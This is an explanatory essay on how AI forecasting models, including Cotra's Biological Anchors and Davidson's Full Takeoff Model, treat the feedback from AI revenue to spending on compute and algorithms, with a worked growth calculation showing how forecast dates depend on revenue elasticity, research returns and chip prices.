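# How forecasting models treat the feedback from AI revenue to spending on compute and algorithms

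## How income from AI can pay for further AI progress

The economic loop in AI development is a cycle in which better AI brings in more money, and the money pays for the computer chips and research that make AI better still. Anyone who tries to forecast when AI will reach some level of ability has to decide what to do about this cycle. The forecast needs a figure for future compute (the processing power that chips supply), compute costs money, and the money depends partly on how good AI has become by then. The cycle has five steps:

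1. Capability: a company trains a model that can do something earlier models could not, such as finish a day's programming work without help.
2. Revenue or output: customers pay for the model, or, for an economy as a whole, the model's work adds to total production.
3. Budget: the company sets aside part of its income for further AI development, and investors and lenders may add to it.
4. Chips and research: the budget buys or rents chips and pays for researchers and data.
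5. Capability: more chips and better methods produce a better model, and the cycle starts again.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". Her evidence is that OpenAI's compute and revenue each grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't establish that revenue paid for the compute, because the two would also have risen together if investors had paid for it and the added compute had let the company serve more customers.

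Only part of the value that AI creates pays for further AI progress. Customers keep some of it, so a company's revenue is smaller than its model's economic benefit. The company also spends part of its budget on marketing and on chips that serve existing customers, neither of which directly helps develop the next model.

### Measuring the steps

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result once took 900 units of compute and now takes 300, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that uses four times the physical compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

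The researcher Tom Davidson estimates in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* that the effective compute of the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the preceding decade. In his rough breakdown, higher spending multiplied effective compute by about 3.2 each year, better algorithms by 2.5 and cheaper chips by 1.3. Because spending was the largest factor, forecasts depend heavily on where the money comes from.

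Multiplying the two quantities is probably too simple, because it treats an algorithmic gain as equally valuable in training runs of any size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale. A better algorithm may therefore have little effect until somebody pays for a training run large enough to benefit from it.

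AI capability has no natural unit. One common measure is the time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its time horizon at 80% is shorter.

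Economists measure how strongly one step affects the next with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop strength. Suppose 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%, 1% more capability raises revenue by 2%, and 1% more revenue raises yearly chip purchases by 1%. The elasticities are 0.5, 2 and 1, so the loop strength is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1.

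Growth stays constant when the loop strength is 1, slows when it is lower and speeds up when it is higher. Suppose a company owns 100 chips and buys 20 a year, so its stock grows by 20% a year. By the time it owns 200 chips, a loop strength of 1 means it will buy 40 a year, and growth will still be 20%. With a strength of 0.5 it will buy only 28, and growth will fall to 14%. With a strength of 1.5 it will buy 57, and growth will rise to 28%. When several loops run at once, growth speeds up without outside help if their combined strength exceeds 1.

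If the strength of the feedback loop stayed above one forever, the quantities in the equations would become infinite at a finite date. Growth theorists call this explosive growth, though some authors use the phrase for any very high growth rate, such as 30% a year. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities need not stay constant. A shortage of some input can weaken a loop, so that growth accelerates only temporarily.

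The research part of the cycle has a measure of its own. In a semi-endogenous growth model, ideas come from research effort and get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more effort. Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort. A common form of the model makes the yearly gain in *A* proportional to

*R*^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* gives its growth rate, which is proportional to *R*^λ / *A*^β. That rate holds steady only if λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort. If efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles, the return is 1; if efficiency quadruples, the return is 2.

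This ratio is appealing because researchers can estimate it from two observable growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues do so, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses ratios of the same kind. The method relies on efficiency growing at a steady rate, so it becomes less reliable when progress is speeding up, which is the case that most interests forecasters.

### The research loop

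AI can also help improve itself without earning money. In the research loop, better AI does or speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Some papers call this the core feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides it into two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems. A company could run this loop without customers by keeping its best model unreleased and using it only for research.

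The economic loop can likewise run without the research loop. A company whose algorithms never improved could sell its model, buy more chips, train a larger model by the same methods and sell that. The two loops may also depend on different AI abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that improves rapidly at optimising algorithms but little at the work customers want. This would speed up the research loop but not revenue growth.

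In practice, experimental compute links the loops. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments, broadly defined. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas but the chips for testing them grew only with the company's budget, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested, and the budget would limit the speed of the research loop.

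How tightly experimental compute limits algorithmic progress is an important open question. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take the extreme case in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a runaway research loop from the start. At the other extreme, cleverer researchers would learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, so the research loop could run for a long time on chips that a company already has. Cunningham and colleagues report an attempt to use changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental compute to estimate how far the labour can replace the compute, but the results were inconclusive.

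Research on chips belongs partly to each loop. Davidson's slides show it as a separate chain, in which better AI speeds up hardware progress, which makes compute cheaper and so improves AI again. AI could help design a better chip even if it earned no revenue, but someone would still have to pay for the factory and buy the chips.

### One company and the whole economy

Cunningham and colleagues say the same equations can describe either a single AI company, with revenue as its output, or a whole economy, with gross domestic product as its output. The limits on spending are very different in the two cases.

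A single company can often buy more chips without much effect on their price, so doubling its budget gets it nearly twice the compute. It can also take customers from its rivals, which gives it more revenue to spend on AI but may add nothing to the industry's total revenue. To get twice as many chips, the industry as a whole needs new factories, data centres and power supplies, and prices may rise until these are ready.

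Investment in an economy cannot outgrow output indefinitely. If AI investment started at 1% of output and doubled every year while output stayed constant, it would reach 64% after six years. Long before then, people would have to give up a lot of consumption and other investment, so AI spending could keep rising at that pace only if AI had made the economy much larger. A single company's revenue can grow rapidly for years without the economy becoming much larger.

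Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that higher output lets people save more and build more machines, but diminishing returns to capital ordinarily keep growth steady. AI changes this because it lets capital do work that once needed people, and investment can multiply chips in a way that it cannot multiply workers. In their framework, growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. They concede that tasks only humans can do may hold back everything else, an important obstacle that the simple version of the argument leaves out.

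### Three ways to put spending into a model

Modellers either set the path of spending in advance (exogenous spending) or have the model calculate it from revenue, output or expected profit (endogenous spending). Endogenous spending can follow a rule or result from a choice made within the model.

Whitfill and colleagues use a fixed path for compute, based on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and steady growth in compute after that. Developments in AI within the model do not change this path, so even if AI automated half the economy in 2028, OpenAI would still spend what it had projected in 2025. This makes the forecast easy to inspect, and anyone with a different view of spending can substitute another path.

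A spending path fixed in advance may still implicitly include the feedback from AI revenue. OpenAI presumably allowed for future revenue when it projected its spending, and a historical trend already includes whatever AI revenue contributed to past budgets. A modeller who adds an explicit feedback loop to such a path risks counting the same revenue twice.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model sets investment in AI by a rule, without calculating whether the investment will be profitable. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model advances in time steps, and the output of each step helps determine the capital and compute available in the next. Investment also rises faster once people "wake up" to AI's economic potential. Spending therefore responds to progress, but Davidson chooses the trigger and the size of the response.

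The remaining approach treats spending as a choice by forward-looking investors. The research group Epoch AI comes close to this in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the world economy. In place of investors, the model has an imaginary planner who divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. Epoch AI uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Actual profit-seeking firms would underinvest in research because they would consider only the benefits they could capture, and an optional part of the model accounts for this.

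In a model of this type, spending can rise today because of what AI will produce years from now. The basic version of *GATE* gives the planner perfect foresight, which real investors lack. Another optional part replaces perfect foresight with uncertain beliefs about how much compute is needed for automation, which investors revise as results come in.

### Money that arrives before the revenue

Expectations of future income directly affect AI budgets. Shareholders provide money now in return for a claim on later profits. A cloud provider may build a data centre and rent it to an AI company under a multi-year contract. The provider's spending is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres. Either way, the AI company can use the chips before its customers have paid for them. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill was about twice its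 revenue, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Companies have to make some commitments in advance because construction takes a long time. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it, and lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as ways to support its growth. These sources of money can be hard to separate. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, have invested in it and also buy its products. Money that one of these companies invests in Anthropic can therefore return to the same company as payment for chips.

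Better AI can raise a company's budget by increasing current sales or by raising investors' expectations of future sales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that forecasting models could have the whole budget, including both revenue and fundraising, grow with AI capability. An AI model that impressed investors would then increase the budget for further AI development before it brought in any revenue.

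Confidence in future AI revenue can also weaken. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic's revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its compute commitments, and that the company could struggle to meet them if demand is close to saturation. Existing contracts might keep spending high for a while, but spending could then fall even as AI kept improving. A forecast that includes the feedback from revenue to spending can therefore give later dates than one that extends the spending trend.

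## A worked forecast with spending on trend and spending paid from revenue

A small model shows how much can depend on whether spending is exogenous or endogenous. It follows one AI company until its largest training run uses 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives that multiple as his best guess for the gap between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. The model is an illustration rather than a forecast, because its inputs are rough and it leaves out several things that would matter in practice.

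### The growth equation

This section uses logarithmic growth rates because they add when quantities are multiplied. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year, for example, has a growth rate of ln 2.5, or 0.916.

The company rents its compute by the year. Its training compute grows when it spends more and when each dollar buys more computing power, so the growth rate is *s* + *p*, where *s* is growth in spending and *p* is growth in chip price-performance (computing power per dollar). A fixed share of the budget goes to research compute, which therefore also grows at *s* + *p*. The return to research, *r*, turns this into growth in algorithmic efficiency of *r*(*s* + *p*). Adding the two gives the growth rate of effective compute:

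*g* = (1 + *r*)(*s* + *p*)

If *r* is 1, every extra 1% of compute counts twice, once in the training run and once through better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues derive the same factor of 1 + *r* for growth in time horizons. Algorithmic progress takes time to settle at *r* times the growth in research compute, but they argue that the half-life of this adjustment is only months while compute grows as fast as it does now. They therefore ignore the delay, and the model here also omits it.

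### Spending on trend

In the trend version, spending grows 2.5-fold a year whatever happens to revenue, which is close to the recent US growth rate. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI compute rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. The paper infers these figures from data centres' electricity use and chip rental prices, not from company accounts.

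Price-performance improves by 37% a year, a growth rate of 0.315. That is a cautious figure: Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The return to research is 1, the value that Cunningham and colleagues use because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Then:

*g* = 2 × (0.916 + 0.315) = 2.46

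A 10,000-fold rise is 9.21 in logs, so it takes 9.21 / 2.46, or about 3.7 years.

The implied growth in algorithmic efficiency is 3.4-fold a year, close to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold. The choice of spending trend affects the forecast more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Those rates would shorten the wait to 3.3 and 2.7 years, respectively.

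### Spending paid from revenue

In the loop version, the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, so spending grows exactly as fast as revenue. Let *e* be the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute: 1% more effective compute brings in *e*% more revenue. Growth in spending is then *e* × *g*, and the growth equation becomes

*g* = (1 + *r*)(*eg* + *p*)

Solving for *g* gives

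*g* = (1 + *r*)*p* / (1 − (1 + *r*)*e*)

The term (1 + *r*)*e* is the loop strength. Extra revenue buys training compute, which contributes *e*, and research compute, which contributes *r* × *e*.

Suppose *e* is 0.3. An extra 1% of effective compute raises revenue by 0.3%, which pays for 0.3% more compute. Since compute counts twice, effective compute rises by a further 0.6%. That 0.6% produces another 0.36%, and so on, until the original 1% has become 2.5%. Without this feedback, cheaper chips and the research they make possible would give growth of 0.63 a year. The feedback multiplies this by 2.5, to 1.57, so the 10,000-fold rise takes about 5.9 years. If *e* is 0.4, the multiplier is 5 and the same rise takes about 2.9 years.

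| Elasticity *e* | Loop strength | Yearly multiple of spending | Growth rate *g* | Years to a 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 14.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.57 | 5.9 |
| 0.372 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 2.46 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.15 | 2.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 17 | 6.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | none | none |

The two versions give the same date when *e* is about 0.37. At this break-even elasticity, revenue grows 2.5-fold a year, which is enough to fund the spending trend on its own. The loop version gives a later date than the trend version if the elasticity is lower, and an earlier date if it is higher.

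At 0.5 the loop strength is 1 and the equation has no solution, because *g* would have to equal *g* + 0.63. Above 0.5 growth keeps speeding up and never settles at a steady rate, so the negative number the formula returns doesn't mean that effective compute shrinks. Below 0.5 the feedback loop still exists but causes no lasting acceleration.

### How sensitive the loop version is

Below the threshold, each increase of 0.1 in *e* brings the date forward by 2.9 years. Close to the threshold, that is most or all of the remaining wait. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the wait, and going from 0.4 to 0.45 halves it again.

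A forecaster would therefore need to know *e* quite precisely, and the evidence is poor. A rough estimate divides past growth in revenue by past growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at threefold a year, or 1.10 in natural logs. If OpenAI's effective compute grew by 2.46 a year in logs, as in the trend version, *e* would be 0.45 and the 10,000-fold rise would take only 1.6 years.

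In that calculation, all of the revenue growth comes from effective compute. Some of it presumably came from people hearing about ChatGPT, from new sales staff and from businesses slowly working out how to use models they could already buy. If effective compute accounted for three quarters of the growth, *e* would be 0.33 and the wait would be 4.8 years. Cunningham and colleagues list revenue growth as the existing evidence on how AI budgets respond to capability, but they do not estimate the elasticity.

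The return to research has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across the whole process of building a model, improves tenfold a year. With research inputs tripling over the same period, *r* would be about 2.1. The trend version would then take 2.4 years instead of 3.7. The loop version with *e* at 0.3 would take eight months instead of 5.9 years, because the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.32. The eight-month result isn't credible, and it shows how unreliable the formula is near its threshold.

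Chip prices also matter much more in the loop version, where falling prices are the only source of growth from outside the loop. Using Epoch AI's 49% for price-performance shortens the forecast in the trend version only from 3.7 to 3.5 years, but in the loop version with *e* at 0.3 it shortens the forecast from 5.9 to 4.6 years. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the steady growth rate in the loop version would be zero for any *e* below 0.5.

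### Counting the loop twice

Adding the loop to the historical spending trend counts some AI revenue twice, and the error can be large enough to reverse the loop's effect on the forecast date. Suppose spending grows by the usual 0.916 plus *e* × *g* from revenue, with *e* at 0.3. Then *g* is 2.46 / 0.4, or about 6.2, and the 10,000-fold rise takes 1.5 years. Spending would have to grow almost 16-fold each year. Double counting therefore puts the date about two years earlier than the trend does, whereas counting the revenue once with the same elasticity puts it about two years later.

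A modeller can avoid this by separating the part of the trend that revenue explains from the rest. With *e* at 0.3 and effective compute growing at 2.46, revenue grows 2.1-fold a year while spending grows 2.5-fold. The ratio of spending to revenue therefore rises by about 19% a year, and investors or lenders have to cover the difference. The loop version gives the same 3.7 years as the trend if the ratio keeps rising at that pace, and 5.9 years if it stops rising immediately.

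With *e* at 0.4, revenue on the trend path grows 2.7-fold a year, faster than spending. The company could then afford more compute than the trend projects, so including the loop moves the date earlier. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how the ratio of spending to revenue changes, and a spending trend contains no information about that ratio.

### A lag between revenue and chips

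The loop version has so far assumed that revenue turns into working chips at once, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

A fixed lag doesn't change the steady growth rate. If revenue grows 1.6-fold every year, then revenue from two years ago also grows 1.6-fold every year, and so does spending based on it. Algebraically, growth now depends on growth one lag earlier:

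*g*(now) = (1 + *r*)(*p* + *e* × *g*(one lag ago))

When growth is the same at both times, this is the equation without the lag.

The lag does slow the response when growth is changing. With each lag that passes, the gap between growth and its steady rate is multiplied by the loop strength. Suppose a company growing at the trend rate of 2.46 switches to paying for compute from revenue, with a two-year lag and *e* at 0.3. The steady rate is 1.57, but growth is 2.11 for the first two years, 1.89 for the next two and 1.77 for the two after that. The 10,000-fold rise therefore takes 4.7 years, compared with 5.9 at the steady rate. With *e* at 0.4, growth climbs from 2.46 towards 3.15, and the rise takes 3.5 years, compared with 2.9 at the steady rate.

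A two-year lag therefore narrows the gap between these two cases from about three years to a little over one, because over so short a period much of the spending depends on revenue earned before the forecast began. The lag also makes the effect of the threshold less drastic. With *e* at 0.5, the model now has a solution for growth, which rises by 0.63 every two years without limit. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their own calibration partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

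### What the model leaves out

Outside finance appears in the loop version only as a fixed ratio of spending to revenue. A single change in that ratio can matter as much as the loop. With *e* at 0.3, if investors allowed the company to double its spending relative to revenue, effective compute would end up 32 times higher once the extra revenue had fed back into spending, and the wait would fall from 5.9 years to about 3.6. Investors may not go much further than that in one step. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they are unlikely to fund an enormous expansion all at once, because it would cost so much and the returns are deeply uncertain.

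The model also lets the company buy any amount of compute at the going price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's stock of compute because they use only part of it, and that they may be able to keep doing so for only a few more years. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the company's compute could grow no faster than that, the 10,000-fold rise would take 5.0 years however high its revenue.

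In the model, AI does no research. Suppose instead that 1% more effective compute also raised research effort by 0.1%, because better AI did some of the researchers' work. With *r* at 1, this would add 0.1 to the loop strength, and the wait with *e* at 0.3 would fall from 5.9 years to 4.4. The strengths can be added in a case this simple. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive the general condition for acceleration when many loops interact.

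Finally, the model keeps *e* constant, which assumes that customers never run out of uses for better AI. With *e* at 0.4, a 10,000-fold rise requires revenue to grow 40-fold. A company starting from OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025, about $20 billion, would need to reach $800 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, threefold yearly growth would take AI companies' revenue past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, but few companies have grown so fast for so long. The only standout case Epoch AI found outside the United States was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which took five years to go from $10 billion to $100 billion. That is about 1.6-fold a year, the pace of revenue growth in the loop version with *e* at 0.3. If *e* began at 0.4 and fell to 0.2 after the first hundredfold rise in effective compute, the full 10,000-fold rise would take 5.9 years, twice as long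 as with *e* constant at 0.4.

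## Biological Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 fixes the path of AI spending in advance. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 starts from Cotra's framework and lets spending respond to what AI can do. Both came out of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Comparing the two models' forecast dates doesn't isolate the effect of the economic loop, because Davidson's model also contains the research loop, and his published results mostly combine the two.

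### Biological Anchors: a fixed spending path

Cotra estimates when someone will be able to afford the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra first estimates how much compute that run would need with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with biological systems, such as the human brain, and trends in machine learning. The estimates span many powers of ten, with a median of about 10^35 operations. Davidson uses 10^36 because his target, AI that can do all cognitive tasks, is harder.

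The second step is to project how large training runs will become. Davidson's full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, lists Cotra's best guesses:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, or about $200 billion. After that it grows by 3% a year.
- Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until it approaches a maximum.
- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, also up to a maximum.

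Growth rates in this section are logarithmic, as in the worked forecast above, so doubling every 2.5 years is a rate of 28%. Three such rates add up to 84%, so effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year. Once spending hits its ceiling, the total falls to 59%, or 1.8-fold a year. Effective compute would take 11 years to grow 10,000-fold at the faster pace and 15 at the slower one.

A rough calculation shows how these assumptions lead to a date around 2050. On Cotra's path, the largest training run costs about $4 billion in 2030, which would buy roughly 8 × 10^29 operations' worth of effective compute. Spending reaches $200 billion 14 years later, in 2044. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of about 140,000 but is still only about a ninth of 10^36. At the slower pace, the remaining growth takes nearly four years, which gives 2048. Davidson puts Cotra's best guess for this case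 at 2050.

Nothing that AI does before then changes any of the three paths.

### From compute to output in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model has three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs. They cover ordinary goods and services, research on chips, and research on algorithms. Each uses capital, human labour and effective compute. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists two further inputs, the level of automation and general productivity. Labour and general productivity follow fixed paths.

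Effective compute enters each equation in two ways. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the world's total stock determines how many AI systems can work on those tasks. AI takes over a task only when both are large enough, though the stock of chips is rarely the obstacle.

Davidson measures automation by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and would take an organisation that prioritised it less than a year. In the best-guess case, a training run of 10^32 operations produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and one of 10^36 produces AI that can do all of them, which is the 10,000-fold gap used in the worked forecast. The model's code calculates the other levels with a formula, which puts 50% of tasks at about 5 × 10^33 operations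 and 6% at about 5 × 10^30.

The size of the gap is very uncertain, and Davidson considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible. The low estimates are based on the fact that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale might be enough. The high estimates reflect AI's uneven abilities, since AI could automate a fifth of all tasks by exploiting its speed and memory and still be far from doing the rest. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly farm work, with methods that came nowhere near automating everything.

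A simplified version of the equation for goods and services is

*Y* = *K*^0.5 × *L*^(0.5(1−*f*)) × *C*^(0.5*f*)

Here *Y* is world output, *K* is capital, *L* is human labour, *C* is the effective compute running AI systems, and *f* is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. When *f* is 0, compute contributes nothing and this is a textbook growth model, and when *f* is 1, compute has replaced labour entirely. Increasing compute by 1% raises output by 0.5*f*%. The worked forecast kept the elasticity of revenue constant, but in Davidson's model the corresponding elasticity starts near zero and rises to 0.1 when AI does 20% of tasks and 0.5 when it does them all.

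The full model replaces this equation with one that allows for bottlenecks, in which extra output on one task only partly makes up for too little on another. If AI does a share *x* of tasks, human workers can concentrate on the rest, which alone multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). Under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would raise this multiple to at most 1/(1 − *x*)^3. Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by between two and eight. A shortage of capital would limit the gain further. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task, without more machines or buildings, would raise world output only about sixfold.

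### The wake-up rule

Investment switches to a faster growth rate at the "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Half of world output, or about $50 trillion a year, goes to labour, so automating 6% of tasks could add roughly $3 trillion a year.

Davidson expected a switch of this kind because he believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while annual investment in AI software and AI chips in 2022 was in the tens of billions. The table gives his central estimates of yearly growth before and after the switch.

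| Input | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and equipment for chip research | 4% | 17% |
| Labour for algorithm research | 20% | 25% |
| World spending on chips | about 20% (to 2030) | 22% |
| Share of the world's compute used in the largest training run | none after 2030 | 75% |

Chip spending barely speeds up after wake-up because Davidson assumes that demand for chips will then far exceed what factories can make. His figure is therefore an estimate of how fast factories can expand. He based the 22% on the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. He calls estimates of this kind "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

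Most of the acceleration comes from the last row. Davidson expects spending on the largest training run to rise about 400-fold between 2022 and 2030, from $10 million to $4 billion. From then until wake-up, the largest run grows only as fast as the world's stock of compute. After wake-up, developers rapidly increase the share of that stock they devote to a single run, up to a limit of about 10%. Together with the growth in chip production, this makes spending on the largest run grow at 97%, or 2.6-fold a year. This pace is temporary because, by 2030, the share can rise only ten- to a hundredfold before it reaches the limit, and at 75% a year it rises tenfold in about three years. Once the share reaches the limit, growth in spending on the largest run slows to 22%.

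The rule also moves existing chips into research. The share of the world's compute that runs AI systems working on better algorithms rises quickly to a cap of 10% in the full report and 20% in the later summary. Total chip spending is also capped, at 10% of world output, but in most simulations AI can do every cognitive task before spending gets that high.

The switch is a crude version of the economic loop. It depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has paid for it, and the growth rates after wake-up are the same whether AI companies are hugely profitable or losing money. A separate rule creates an ordinary feedback loop. If AI makes world output grow faster, chip spending grows faster by the same number of percentage points. For example, if world output grows at 5% instead of 3%, chip spending after wake-up grows at 24% instead of 22%.

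### One pass round the loop

We can work through one year of the simplified equations by hand. Suppose wake-up has happened and the largest training run has just reached 10^32 operations, so AI can do 20% of tasks. Suppose also that the compute used to run AI systems is growing at 100% a year, the round figure in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

1. Output: AI adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 100%, or 10 percentage points, to the growth of world output.
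2. Investment: chip spending grows by the same 10 points more, at 32% instead of 22%.
3. Algorithm research: humans do 80% of the work and their numbers grow at 25%, while AI does 20% and its compute grows at 100%. Total research effort therefore grows at 40%. Each doubling of cumulative effort doubles algorithmic efficiency 1.25 times, so efficiency eventually grows at 50% instead of 31%.
4. Chip research: effort grows at about 29% instead of 17%, but this makes little difference within a year. Progress depends on all the research done so far, which takes years to respond, and factories then have to make the new designs.

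| Yearly growth | Without AI's work | With AI doing 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in the largest run | 75% | 75% |
| Chip spending | 22% | 32% |
| Computing power per dollar | 23% | 23% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% | 50% |
| Effective compute in the largest run | 151% | 180% |

The largest training run therefore grows about sixfold over the year instead of 4.5-fold. That is enough for AI to do about 34% of tasks, compared with 31% if AI had done no work. In the next pass, with *f* at 0.34, the same arithmetic gives growth of about 200%, or 7.4-fold.

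In the first pass, the economic loop supplies 10 of the 29 extra percentage points and the research loop supplies 19. Both figures are probably too high, because the simplified equations leave out bottlenecks and assume that algorithm research responds immediately. The finding that the research loop contributes more is more reliable. Davidson calculates that AI's contribution to research overtakes the growth in human research effort when AI does about 25% of tasks, but that its contribution to chip spending overtakes the 22% trend only at about 45%. One reason is that capital accounts for half of goods production, and AI doesn't replace it. Davidson also assumes that AI labour goes disproportionately into research and gives chip factories no such priority, which he considers conservative.

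### The results

Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20% of tasks and AI that could automate all of them. With best-guess inputs, it lasts about five years. If AI did no work and only human investment grew, it would last about 12 years, so automation shortens it by a factor of about 2.5.

Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* puts the median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks at 2045 and the median length of takeoff at 3.6 years. Davidson's summary gives medians of 2043 and 2.9 years. In that version, a tenth of the runs reach full automation before 2030 and at least a tenth don't reach it this century.

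Takeoff is shorter in the random runs than in the best-guess case partly because the typical gap is smaller. Davidson discarded draws implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

The forecast depends heavily on how difficult full automation is assumed to be. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. Doubling the return to algorithm research, from 1.25 to 2.5, brings the date forward by about three years. The best-guess date moves about five years earlier if AI systems can make up for less training by running for longer on each problem.

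### How much of the shift comes from the economic loop

Cotra's 2050 and Davidson's 2045 aren't directly comparable, because 2050 comes from a single best-guess case and 2045 is the median of many random runs. The five-year gap therefore can't be attributed simply to the feedback from output to spending. The best-guess dates are 2050 for Cotra and 2044 for Davidson, and the medians are 2053 and 2043. Even the best-guess comparison understates the difference, because Cotra's date is for transformative AI and Davidson's is for full automation, which is harder to reach.

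Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to the work that AI does before full automation. This work speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and it raises world output, which pays for more chips. He attributes about two more years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run. The total exceeds the six-year difference between the best-guess dates because other features of his model push the date later.

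No published run turns off the economic loop and leaves the research loop on, so the first six years can't be divided exactly between the two loops. The growth of world output in the random runs gives a rough estimate. Ten years before full automation, output doubles every 21 years, close to its normal pace. Five years before, it doubles every 8.4 years, and two years before, every 2.4 years.

Adding up the growth above the normal 3% suggests that, two years before full automation, chip spending is a little less than twice what it would have been without AI's effect on output. At the pace of progress that Davidson expects from human investment alone, doubling compute saves about eight months. Output grows much faster in the final two years, but by then algorithms and chips are improving so quickly that extra spending saves little time. Higher output therefore probably accounts for roughly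 one of the six years, and faster research for most of the rest. This estimate combines medians from different runs and ignores indirect effects, such as the extra research that the additional chips make possible.

The wake-up rule probably matters more. Davidson ranks seven inputs as most important for the length of takeoff, and none of them concerns growth in investment, but that ranking doesn't cover the date of full automation. A critic who objected to how the code spreads tasks over levels of compute came closest to testing the wake-up date.

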